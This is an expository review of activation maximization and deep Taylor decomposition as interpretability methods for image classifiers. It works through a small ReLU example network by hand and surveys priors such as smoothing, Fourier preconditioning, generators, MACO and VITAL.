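# Activation maximization and deep Taylor decomposition: what they show about neural networks, and where they fail

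## What the two methods ask of a trained network

Activation maximization and deep Taylor decomposition are interpretability methods, which aim to help people understand what a trained neural network does. Researchers have used both mostly on networks that classify images. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced activation maximization, which searches for an input that makes a chosen part of the network respond as strongly as possible. The result is a synthesized image. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Bach and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep Taylor decomposition, which takes one output that the network computed for one input and divides its value among the features of that input. When the input is an image, the result is a heatmap of each pixel's share.

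Some basic facts about networks, and the question each method addresses, determine how far we can treat either kind of picture as evidence of how a network reaches its outputs.

### Units, layers and scores

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer consists of units, also called neurons. A unit takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, a tutorial that treats both methods side by side, write the activation of unit k as

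a_k = σ(Σ_j a_j·w_jk + b_k)

where the a_j are the activations in the layer below, w_jk is the weight on the connection from unit j to unit k, b_k is the bias and σ is the nonlinear function.

Most of the theory behind deep Taylor decomposition concerns networks in which σ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. For example, a unit with a single input x, a weight of 2 and a bias of −4 computes max(0, 2x − 4). At x = 5 its activation is 6. At x = 1 the sum is −2, so the activation is 0 and the unit is inactive.

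Image networks usually contain convolutional layers, in which one small set of weights slides across the whole image and produces a map of activations, called a channel, instead of a single number. The word "unit" covers both channels and single neurons.

Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. Both methods work on the trained network and do not change its weights or biases.

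The last layer of a classifier has one unit for each class, and the raw value of that unit is the class's score, or logit. A further step called softmax turns the logits S into probabilities:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

The probability of "dog" can rise because the dog logit rises or because the logits of all the other classes fall. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits because they wanted an image that showed the class itself and not just the absence of other classes. *Feature Visualization* (2017), published in the online journal Distill, describes logits as the evidence for each class and probabilities as the likelihood of each class given that evidence.

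### Gradients and linear regions

The partial derivative of an output f with respect to an input feature x_i measures how fast f changes when only that feature changes slightly. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per feature. Backpropagation computes it as in training, except that the image varies while the weights stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues interpret a large entry in the gradient as a sign that a small change to that pixel would change the class score a lot.

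The output of the one-input unit above has gradient 2 where x is greater than 2 and gradient 0 where x is less than 2, so its graph is two straight pieces joined at a corner. Larger ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, in more dimensions. As long as the set of active units stays the same, each active unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged and each inactive unit passes on zero, so the network computes only weighted sums with added constants. A chain of these is itself a weighted sum with an added constant. For all inputs that share the same active units, the output is therefore w·x + c, where the vector w and the constant c are fixed and w is the gradient.

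*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) describes a network with two inputs, x and y, and two hidden layers (layers between input and output) of three ReLU units each. Where x is positive and y is larger than x, the first two units of each hidden layer are active and the third is not. Throughout this region, the network reduces to a linear function that outputs −x. Elsewhere it outputs 0 or −y.

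A linear region is a connected set of inputs on which a ReLU network has one constant gradient. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) uses essentially this definition, but Stargalla and colleagues found six definitions in common use that do not agree with one another. Their six-unit network has three linear regions when counted by the function it computes, and seven when counted by on/off patterns.

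A network can have a very large number of linear regions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, give an upper bound of 2^N for a network with N hidden units, because each unit is either on or off. According to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), deep networks with random initial weights have, on average, far fewer regions than the maximum possible. Counting the regions exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size. Stargalla and colleagues proved that even with one hidden layer, no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. Researchers thus have no simple way to know how far the linear region around a given photograph extends in an image classifier. Sixt and Landgraf suspect that such regions are tiny, which would seriously constrain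 any method that needs to stay inside one.

### The first-order Taylor expansion

Deep Taylor decomposition needs to stay inside one because of the theorem from which it takes its name. In one variable, the first-order Taylor expansion estimates a function at x from its value and slope at some reference point x̃:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + f′(x̃)·(x − x̃)

With several variables, the slope becomes the gradient and the correction becomes a sum:

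f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃)·(x_i − x̃_i) + ε

Each term of the sum belongs to exactly one input feature, which makes the expansion useful for dividing an output among the inputs. The remainder ε contains the higher-order terms. Montavon and colleagues (2015) leave these out because most of them involve several pixels and are hard to assign to any one pixel.

In a ReLU network, the remainder is zero if x and x̃ lie in the same linear region. For example, the unit max(0, 2x − 4) equals 6 at x = 5. Expanding it around x̃ = 3, where the value and slope are both 2, gives 2 + 2·2 = 6, which is exact. Expanding it around x̃ = 1, where the value and slope are both 0, gives 0, because 1 and 5 lie on different linear pieces of the function. Sixt and Landgraf point out that, for ReLU networks in general, the error is unbounded when the reference point lies outside the input's linear region.

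If all the biases are zero, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. The constant c then disappears, and f(x) equals the sum of each input value times its own partial derivative. These products form the attribution known as gradient × input. Deep Taylor decomposition instead makes a separate expansion at each unit, around a reference input called a root point, and passes the resulting shares (the relevances) back layer by layer.

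### Interpreting a unit and explaining a prediction

Erhan and colleagues wanted to visualize "what a unit computes in an arbitrary layer of a deep network". They reasoned that the pattern a unit responds to most strongly could be a good first approximation of what the unit does. This pattern describes the unit in general rather than its response to a particular photograph.

The 2015 paper by Montavon and colleagues mentions methods that seek a general understanding of a trained model, but it focuses on single data points, for which some portions of the model may be irrelevant. For example, a hypothetical unit that responds to wheels may matter a great deal to how a network recognizes trucks, yet contribute nothing to the score of one truck whose wheels are out of the frame.

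One way to move from the general question to the particular one is to restrict the search. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues consider adding a term η·‖x − x0‖² that keeps the synthesized image close to a given input x0, with a larger η making the search more local. But as η grows, the synthesized image converges on x0 itself, which the user already had. Montavon and colleagues therefore look for the features of x0 that make it an example of the class, rather than for a good example of the class near x0.

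This also distinguishes an explanation from a gradient alone. In the tutorial's example, the gradient of a car detector shows what would make an image more or less like a car, whereas an explanation should show what makes it a car.

The tutorial defines an interpretation as "the mapping of an abstract concept", such as a predicted class, "into a domain that the human can make sense of". People can make sense of images and text, but not of word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model). The tutorial defines an explanation as "the collection of features of the interpretable domain", such as pixels or words, that "have contributed for a given example to produce a decision". By these definitions, a synthesized image is an interpretation and a heatmap is an explanation.

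Other authors draw the same distinction in different terms. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the two kinds of analysis global and local. They add that prototypes, their word for synthesized images, are little help in working out which features of a given example count for or against an output, say when the example is near the decision boundary. The Distill article uses "feature visualization" and "attribution", and notes that the terms are not standard. The 2015 paper, for instance, calls its subject the "interpretation" of individual predictions, which is explanation under the 2017 definitions.

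### A functional aim

The tutorial limits "understanding" to a functional understanding of the model, as opposed to a mechanistic or algorithmic one. The goal is to characterize the model's behavior as a black box, without "trying to elucidate its inner workings or shed light on its internal representations".

It would be unfair to fault a heatmap for leaving out the intermediate steps of the computation when it was never meant to show them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, notes that attribution methods identify which inputs matter but not the computation that links inputs to outputs. It considers such methods useful for triage, debugging and first audits. It reserves the word "mechanistic" for work that engages with a model's internals and tests causal claims by intervening on them, for example by switching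 a component off. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likewise holds that a saliency map may show what the output is sensitive to without explaining the mechanism. None of this is an objection to the tutorial, which had said much the same about its own aim.

But a heatmap can still fail to explain the function it is meant to explain. The logits for "cat" and "dog" are different functions of the same image, so a method that explains them should generally produce a different heatmap for each.

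Barez and colleagues note that two models with identical behavior may carry out radically different computations. A strictly functional account would have to treat those models alike, but deep Taylor decomposition need not, because it works through the weights and activations of individual units. The 2015 paper aims to reconcile approaches that treat the network as a plain function with approaches that pass messages along its connections. The method's aim is functional, but its procedure relies on the network's internals, and it is not obvious that the procedure guarantees a functional explanation.

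The standard for activation maximization depends on the user. The tutorial mainly applies the method to a top-layer unit that represents a class, which is a functional use. Erhan and colleagues applied it to hidden units to find out what those units compute, and any answer is a claim about the network's internals. It seems reasonable to hold a synthesized image of a hidden unit to the stricter test of whether it helps explain what the unit does when the network processes ordinary inputs.

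*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) divides the field into three questions: where the evidence for an output comes from, what a model encodes consistently across inputs, and how its internal computations assemble the evidence. The heatmaps from deep Taylor decomposition address the first question, and the images synthesized by activation maximization address the second. Neither method alone addresses the third.

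### A network small enough to work by hand

The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, neither of which may be negative, two hidden ReLU units and one output:

h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)

f = h1 + h2

All biases are zero, and f serves as a logit. The network has the same design as the one-layer "detection-pooling" network that Montavon and colleagues use to introduce their method in their 2015 paper, in which a layer of ReLU units feeds a single output that sums them. The second input has a negative weight in h1 and a positive weight in h2. At the input (2, 1), h1 = max(0, 4 − 1) = 3 and h2 = max(0, 2 + 1) = 3, so f = 6.

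## Searching for the input a unit responds to most (2009 to 2014)

### From dataset images to synthesized images

Activation maximization has a precedent in neuroscience. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat images on a screen while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for oriented edges. The simplest counterpart for an artificial network is to run a large set of images through it and keep those that activate a given unit most, often the top nine. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out several problems with this method. If a top image shows a bird on a branch, we can't tell from that image alone whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch. The top nine may show only one of several kinds of input that the unit prefers, and the dataset may not contain an image that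 would resolve the ambiguity. Erhan and colleagues had similar concerns in 2009, because they did not know how many images to keep for each unit or how to combine them.

A synthesized image does not depend on which images a dataset contains. *Feature Visualization* adds that optimization can separate what causes a unit's response from what merely appears alongside the cause in photographs. Dataset images, however, can show weak and moderate responses as well as the strongest ones.

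*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2011) used both approaches. Le and colleagues trained a network on 10 million unlabeled video frames and looked for a unit that could tell faces from other images. The best unit was 81.7% accurate on 37,000 test images, where always answering "no face" would score 64.8%. The test images that activated it most and the image produced by optimization both suggested that it responds to faces. Le and colleagues noted that top images can reflect noise, while optimization can get stuck at a local optimum. Because the methods have different weaknesses, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone, but it doesn't show how often the unit is wrong, which was on about 18% of the test images.

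### The 2009 algorithm

For unit i in layer j of a network with weights and biases θ, Erhan and colleagues look for the input

x* = arg max h_ij(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where ‖x‖ is the norm of the input, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. By "activation" they mean the unit's weighted sum plus bias, before the nonlinear function. Without the constraint on the norm, the search could raise many units' activations forever just by making the image more intense.

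In the first layer, the answer needs no search. Among all inputs of norm ρ, the one that maximizes w·x points in the same direction as w, so the synthesized image is a rescaled copy of the unit's weights. For deeper units there is generally no such formula, and Erhan and colleagues use gradient ascent. They start from an image whose pixels are random numbers between 0 and 1, compute the gradient g of the activation with respect to the image, and take a step of size η:

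x ← x + η·g

They then rescale x to the average norm of the examples in the dataset. They repeat the step and the rescaling until the activation barely increases.

A deep unit's activation can have many local maxima, so the result may depend on the random starting image. If different starts lead to different images, Erhan and colleagues suggest averaging them, keeping the one with the highest activation, or showing them all.

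They tested the method on a deep belief network and a stacked denoising auto-encoder, two kinds of network that learn from unlabeled data. They used 2.5 million images of handwritten digits, at 28 × 28 pixels, and 100,000 patches of natural images, at 12 × 12, as training data. They ran the search from nine random starting points for each unit and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. The patterns looked like incomplete digits for some third-layer units trained on digits, and like corners for some units trained on natural patches.

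They also fed each unit's synthesized image to the other units. The images mostly activated the units they were made for, so the method was not just finding patterns that excite every unit. But this check used only synthesized images, so it did not show whether the same pattern explains a unit's response to ordinary images. Researchers began to test that with human participants much later.

On natural patches of 20 × 20 pixels, searches from different starting points no longer converged on a single image. Erhan and colleagues suspected that the method had worked before because digits and small patches are relatively simple. They doubted that one simple picture could represent a higher-layer unit for larger images.

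### Images of a class

Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a convolutional network trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes. Because the training used labels, they knew which output unit stood for which class. They replaced the fixed norm with a penalty and looked for the image I that maximizes

S_c(I) − λ·‖I‖²

where S_c is the logit of class c and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network took images with the training-set mean subtracted, so they started from an all-zero image and added the mean back at the end.

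The resulting images each combined several aspects of a class. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) mentions dog faces, fox ears and cup handles among the recognizable features. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues describe such images as mostly gray, with a few edges and patches of color in strategic places, and often unnatural. They are mostly gray because the penalty pushes pixel values toward zero wherever a pixel has little effect on the score.

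Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximizing the softmax probability, but the results were "not visually prominent". This fits their reason for preferring logits, since a probability can also rise when rival logits fall. If two classes both have a logit of 2, for example, lowering the second to −1 lifts the first class from 50% to about 95%, exactly as much as raising its own logit to 5. The gradient of the log-probability contains both routes:

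∂log P_c/∂x = ∂S_c/∂x − Σ_k P_k·∂S_k/∂x

The first term raises the target's logit. Lowering the logits of rival classes also increases the objective, especially when those classes are currently probable.

This may not explain the worse images. *Feature Visualization* suggests that softmax may instead simply be harder to optimize through. The formula gives this some support, since the gradient shrinks toward zero as P_c approaches 1. But the article also reports that a standard remedy for such difficulties did not seem to help.

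Maximizing a class's probability also has an advantage, because it favors features that set the class apart from others. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that an image made to maximize the logit for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, because the two antelopes look alike. The logit is better for finding out what raises a class's own score, and Zhu and Cangelosi still choose it for that reason in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025).

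### The calculation on the example network

In the small network from the previous section, h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − x2), h2 = max(0, x1 + x2) and f = h1 + h2. Neither input may be negative. With λ = 0.5, the objective is the activation minus 0.5·(x1² + x2²).

Where h1 is active, its objective is

2·x1 − x2 − 0.5·(x1² + x2²)

The derivative with respect to x1 is 2 − x1, which is zero at x1 = 2. The derivative with respect to x2 is −1 − x2, which is negative for every permitted x2, so the best x2 is its lower limit, 0. The solution is (2, 0). Where h1 is inactive, only the penalty remains, so the objective cannot exceed 0.

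Gradient ascent from (1, 1) converges to the same point, (2, 0). The derivatives at (1, 1) are 1 and −2, so a step of size 0.5 leads to (1.5, 0). With x2 held at 0, the next steps lead to (1.75, 0) and (1.875, 0). Gradient ascent from (0, 1) fails because h1 is inactive there and its gradient is zero, so the penalty alone shrinks the input to (0, 0). Erhan and colleagues avoid this problem by maximizing the sum before the nonlinear function, 2·x1 − x2, which has the same gradient everywhere.

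For h2, the derivatives are 1 − x1 and 1 − x2, which gives (1, 1).

For f, both hidden units are active wherever x2 is smaller than 2·x1. There the two x2 terms cancel:

f = (2·x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2) = 3·x1

The derivatives of the objective are 3 − x1 and −x2, so the solution is (3, 0). Where x2 > 2·x1, only h2 contributes to f, and the objective cannot exceed 1, its maximum with h2 alone.

| Maximized | Solution (x1, x2) | Activation | Penalty | Objective |
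|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| h2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| f | (3, 0) | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The solution for f does not show that h2 uses x2. It describes the function correctly near (3, 0), where a small change in x2 does not change f. But at the input (0, 1), the output of 1 comes entirely from x2 through h2. Someone who saw only the solution for f could wrongly conclude that the network does not use x2.

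The solution for h1 also has x2 = 0, but here because x2 lowers h1. The synthesized input looks the same whether a feature lowers a unit's sum or has no effect on it. Another test is needed to distinguish the two cases, such as a search for inputs that lower the sum.

### Why unconstrained search gives unreadable images

On large image networks, gradient ascent without a strong constraint usually produces fine, noisy patterns that people can't interpret. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues ran a version of Simonyan and colleagues' procedure on softmax outputs and continued until the network assigned the target class a probability of 99.99%. Most of the images were unrecognizable. Regularization made the images easier to recognize but slightly lowered the network's confidence.

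Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis is that a classifier only has to separate the classes in its training data. The region of input space it assigns to a class can therefore be much larger than the region that photographs of that class occupy, and nothing steers gradient ascent toward the photographs.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how a faint pattern can have a large effect. If each input value may change by at most ε, a weighted sum w·x rises most when every value with a positive weight increases by ε and every value with a negative weight decreases by ε. With n input values and an average absolute weight of m, the sum rises by ε·m·n. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so even with ε = 0.007 the sum rises by about 1,054 times the average absolute weight.

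They tried this on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%, yet the added pattern did not look related to 3s and 7s. For a linear model, this pattern follows exactly from the weights, so it accurately shows what the model responds to even though people cannot interpret it.

However, deep networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that an image and its altered version lie in the same linear region, and found that they did not. The path between them crossed more linear regions than a path in a random direction. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that linearity is enough to produce such patterns, but their argument does not fully describe what happens in a deep network.

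Some of the noise comes from network architecture. Many networks shrink their activation maps by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighborhood, or by strided convolution, which skips positions. *Feature Visualization* notes that both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in ResNet50, a common image network, and found that the gradient's high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so at least part of the pattern does not come from training.

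These images are closely related to adversarial examples, which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered. They started from a correctly classified photograph x and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network assign a chosen wrong label l. In practice they minimized

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the loss is small when the network favors l, and they adjusted c to find the smallest change that worked. The changes were almost invisible, yet they made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, label a variety of photographs "ostrich". The search is much like activation maximization, except that it penalizes distance from a photograph instead of distance from a blank image.

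One way to test this link is to train a network to resist adversarial examples, then repeat the plain search. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) did this with ResNet-50 networks in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. Without regularization, the search produced recognizable features on the adversarially trained networks, but often produced meaningless images on the standard ones. The recognizable features were consistent across starting images and also appeared in the test images that activated the same units most. The search therefore does not have to produce noise, and an unreadable image from a standard network may accurately show something the network responds to.

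It is less clear how much of this is specific to one network. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues also produced unrecognizable images with an evolutionary algorithm, and compared two networks that differed only in their random initial weights. On average, the two networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the images, but both did so with over 99% confidence for only 6.1%. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) likewise warns that unconstrained search can exploit quirks of a specific model and produce images that transfer poorly to others.

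Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, found that optimizing pixels directly still produces adversarial patterns on newer networks such as CLIP models, which map images and text into a shared space. They explain that many different images, some readable and some not, map to the same point in that space. Maximizing the activation is therefore not enough to produce a readable image, and later work on priors and generative models mainly tried to add a preference for readable ones.

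### Single units or directions in a layer

All of this assumes that it makes sense to explain a single unit, which Szegedy and colleagues questioned in the same 2013 paper. If φ(x) is the list of activations in a layer, then the activation of unit i is the dot product of φ(x) with a vector that has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. They replaced this vector with a random vector v, which mixes all the units in the layer, and looked for the images that maximize φ(x)·v.

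They did this with a network trained on handwritten digits and with AlexNet, using real images that were not in the training data. The top images for single units had something recognizable in common, such as a rounded stroke at the bottom of a digit, but the top images for random directions looked just as closely related. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning seems to lie in the whole space of activations rather than in individual units.

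The evidence was a visual comparison of real images, with no measurement and no synthesized images. But *Feature Visualization* reports that Bau, Zhou and colleagues later found single units to be interpretable more often than random directions. The article describes similar experience with both dataset images and synthesized ones. It also shows a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that a unit need not correspond to one concept.

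One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) presents evidence from toy models and an image network that superposition is one cause of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis also found that adversarial training reduces superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, leaving fewer to fit into the same space. This could help explain why Engstrom and colleagues got readable images from adversarially trained networks.

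Activation maximization works for any direction v, because φ(x)·v has a gradient just as a single activation does. In the example network, f is such a direction, with a weight of 1 on each hidden unit, and its solution is as simple as those for h1 and h2. A random mixture of units might produce as clear a synthesized image as a single unit does, so a clear image is weak evidence that the chosen unit is a meaningful part of the network's computation.

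## Making synthesized images readable (2015 to 2026)

A penalty, constraint or generative model that keeps the search near readable images is called a prior because it encodes what images look like, independently of the unit. *Feature Visualization* arranges the options on a spectrum, from no prior to a search limited to photographs from a dataset.

### Smoothing and random shifts

The simplest priors target fine noise. Total variation adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, and the search tries to keep this sum R(x) small while it raises the activation a(x):

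x ← x + ε1·∂a/∂x − ε2·∂R/∂x

Alternatively, the search can blur the image slightly at each step, with r standing for the blur:

x ← r(x) + ε1·∂a/∂x

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that the second form also works for operations r that have no gradient. Both forms remove noise, but they also weaken edges, which are high-frequency features too. A bilateral filter reduces this side effect because it smooths an image while preserving its edges.

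A smoothness penalty can also change what the image appears to show. In the example network, treat x1 and x2 as neighboring pixels and maximize h1 as before, but also subtract their squared difference:

2·x1 − x2 − 0.5·(x1² + x2²) − (x1 − x2)²

The solution moves from (2, 0) to (0.8, 0.2), and the activation falls from 4 to 1.4. The second pixel is now above zero only because its neighbor is. Someone who took the result as a picture of what h1 responds to would think x2 raises h1's activation, when x2 lowers it.

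Another approach is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step. A noise pattern that depends on exact pixel positions stops working when the image moves, so the search favors patterns that still work after small changes. *Feature Visualization* used shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling of up to 5%, over 2,560 steps. Even small transformations were very effective, especially when combined with a penalty on high frequencies.

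These priors mostly improve local texture. An image for "bell pepper" may still show scattered pieces of several peppers instead of one whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible reasons, and the image alone cannot show which is right. The network may have learned only local cues such as shiny green skin, or adding more fragments may be easier during the search than coordinating pixels across the whole image.

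### Optimization in Fourier space

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine ripples. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). *Feature Visualization* adjusts these waves instead of the pixels, after rescaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy. It also removes the correlations between colors.

This technique, known as preconditioning, changes the direction of steepest ascent but leaves the objective unchanged. For h1, the sum before the nonlinear function is 2·x1 − x2. If the pixels are written as x1 = s + d and x2 = s − d, where s is their average, the sum becomes s + 3·d. An ordinary gradient step on the pixels raises x1 and lowers x2. But if the search uses the rescaled coordinate d′ = 3·d, the sum is s + d′, and a step of size 1 raises s by 1 and d by 1/3, so x1 rises by 4/3 and x2 also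 rises, by 2/3. With the original penalty, the maximum is still (2, 0), but a search stopped early may produce a noticeably different image.

It is unclear whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also acts as a prior. *Feature Visualization* reports that ordinary gradient ascent keeps improving over exponentially more steps, which suggests that it is slowly approaching the same result. But preconditioning seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even when all other priors are removed.

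### A density model and Bayes' rule

A more principled option is to learn a model p(x) of how probable each image is. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues call this model an expert and maximize

log p(c | x) + log p(x)

where p(c | x) is the classifier's probability for class c. By Bayes' rule, p(x | c) = p(c | x)·p(x) / p(c). Since p(c) does not depend on the image, the solution is the most likely input for the class, provided that both models are accurate.

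The penalty λ·‖x‖² is a special case. Up to a constant, it is the negative log-density of a bell curve centered on zero, so it treats a blank image as the most probable. The Bayesian reading also requires the class probability rather than the logit. Probabilities often gave poor images in earlier work, but *Feature Visualization* reports that very strong generative priors fix this.

### Searching the codes of a generator

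Good density models of photographs are hard to learn and to maximize. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator instead: a network G that turns a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Their generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations in a late layer of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. To visualize unit h, they searched for the code y that maximizes

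a_h(G(y)) − λ·‖y‖

with λ = 0.005. They also kept each number in the code within a range based on real photographs. The gradient passes from the unit through the image to the code, while both networks' weights stay fixed. A small change to the code changes many pixels together, and the search can only reach images that the generator can draw.

The results had natural colors and often showed whole objects. Generators trained on earlier, convolutional layers produced repeated fragments instead. Image quality also fell when Nguyen and colleagues used the same generator to visualize GoogLeNet, and fell further with ResNet-50, whose architecture is less like CaffeNet's. They chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images, and found no correlation between how recognizable an image was and how strongly it activated its unit.

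Montavon and colleagues compared three priors using a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The first prior penalized distance from the average image of the class, the second was a density model, and the third was a generator with a penalty on distance from the average code. The classifier assigned every resulting image to the intended class with full confidence, but only the density model and the generator produced sharp, realistic digits.

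### What a strong prior can hide

The central trade-off is between a prior that is too weak and one that is overfitted. A weak prior can let the search find maxima far from any real data, where the images look unnatural. If the prior is overfitted, the search mostly maximizes p(x), and the image reveals little about the classifier. Montavon and colleagues recommend choosing according to purpose. Someone checking a model for faults should above all avoid an overfitted prior, which could hide them, and a prior that merely favors natural colors may be enough. Someone who trusts the classifier and wants to learn about the class should worry more about a prior that is too weak.

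Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their generator alone determined what the synthesized images looked like. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. They altered the photographs differently for each network, by cutting them into quarters and shuffling the pieces, swapping the color channels, or blurring them. They then used the same generator to synthesize images for units in all three networks. The images for altered classes showed the corresponding cut-up objects, swapped colors or washed-out details, while the images for ordinary classes generally did not.

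This is good evidence that the units influence the result, even when the generator tends to produce something else. But the alterations were large, and all three networks had the architecture that the generator was built around. The test is weaker evidence about small details. For example, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that grass in the image for "lawn mower" makes it more likely that the unit has learned to respond to grass, but a generator trained on photographs of mowers on lawns might add grass anyway.

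Tests on real inputs can help with such doubts. When Nguyen and colleagues synthesized videos for a network that recognizes human activities, the frames did not follow one another smoothly. They suspected that the network did not use the order of frames, and found that shuffling the frames of a real video did not substantially change how the network classified it.

### Units with several kinds of preferred input

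Even a readable image may show only one of the things that activate a unit, and repeating the search from new random images often does not reveal the others. One remedy is to divide a class's training images into groups and start a search from the average of each group. Another is to add random noise at every step of the search.

*Feature Visualization* optimizes several images at once and rewards them for being different. For each image it computes a matrix G whose entry G_ij is the sum, over all positions, of channel i's activation times channel j's. This matrix records which features occur together. The search then maximizes the unit's activation along with a diversity term:

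−Σ_a Σ_b≠a cos(G_a, G_b)

where a and b index the images and the cosine is close to 1 when two matrices are similar.

In one case, a single image suggested that a unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the diverse images had no eyes, which suggested that it responds to fur texture instead. Dataset images broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon similar to fur in color and texture. However, the diversity term can introduce unrelated details, such as eyes, to make the images differ.

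Sometimes the variety comes from the training data. Nguyen and colleagues found that their synthesized images of school buses were often oddly framed, and that only 2% of the training images for that class showed a standard view. They moved the standard views from five such classes into separate classes and trained a new network. Images synthesized for the new classes then showed standard views, including a whole bus with wheels and windows.

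### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

By 2023, Fourier-based search was failing on newer networks, including vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that its images for a transformer had much more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Their method, MACO, sets the magnitude of every wave to its average over a large set of photographs and optimizes only the phases φ:

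x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))

where r holds the fixed magnitudes and F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels. Fel and colleagues chose to optimize phase because people rely on it more than on magnitude to recognize objects. MACO also adds noise and takes random crops at each step.

They made images for 500 classes on each of three networks and showed them to six other classifiers. For images made with FlexiViT, a vision transformer, the other classifiers recognized 64% to 96% of MACO's images and 25% to 61% of the older Fourier method's. MACO's images were also closer to real photographs of the class in the network's intermediate layers. The gap was smaller on FID, a common measure of realism where lower is better. For one transformer, MACO scored 242 and the Fourier method 258.

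They also measured the trade-off between activation and realism. With all of MACO's components, the average logit on FlexiViT was 5.1. When they removed the transparency mask (which hides unimportant parts of the image), the crops and the noise, it rose to 11.7, but the images moved further from real ones.

MACO is a fairly weak prior, since magnitudes alone do not specify any object. This makes it less likely to add content unrelated to the unit, but the trade-off remains. For example, a regular striped pattern has most of its energy at a few frequencies, so MACO cannot produce a pure version of it for a unit that responds most to such stripes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing what a model has learned, including spurious features, may require images that depart from the natural spectrum.

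Results also depend on which units the images represent. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, used MACO to visualize the six units that contributed most to a prediction, then checked whether the network predicted the same class for the new image. It did 92% of the time for ResNet-50 but 11% for a vision transformer. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a layer's activations as a larger set of features, few of them active at once. When they used these features instead of single units, the transformer's rate rose to 99%, while ResNet-50's fell to 83%. At least for that transformer, the choice of units seems to have been a bigger problem than the prior.

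### Matching real images: VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the synthesized image to reference images instead of maximizing the activation. The reference images are random photographs of a class or, for a hidden unit, the image patches that activate it most. The method adjusts the synthesized image until its activations in selected earlier layers have the same distribution as those for the reference images.

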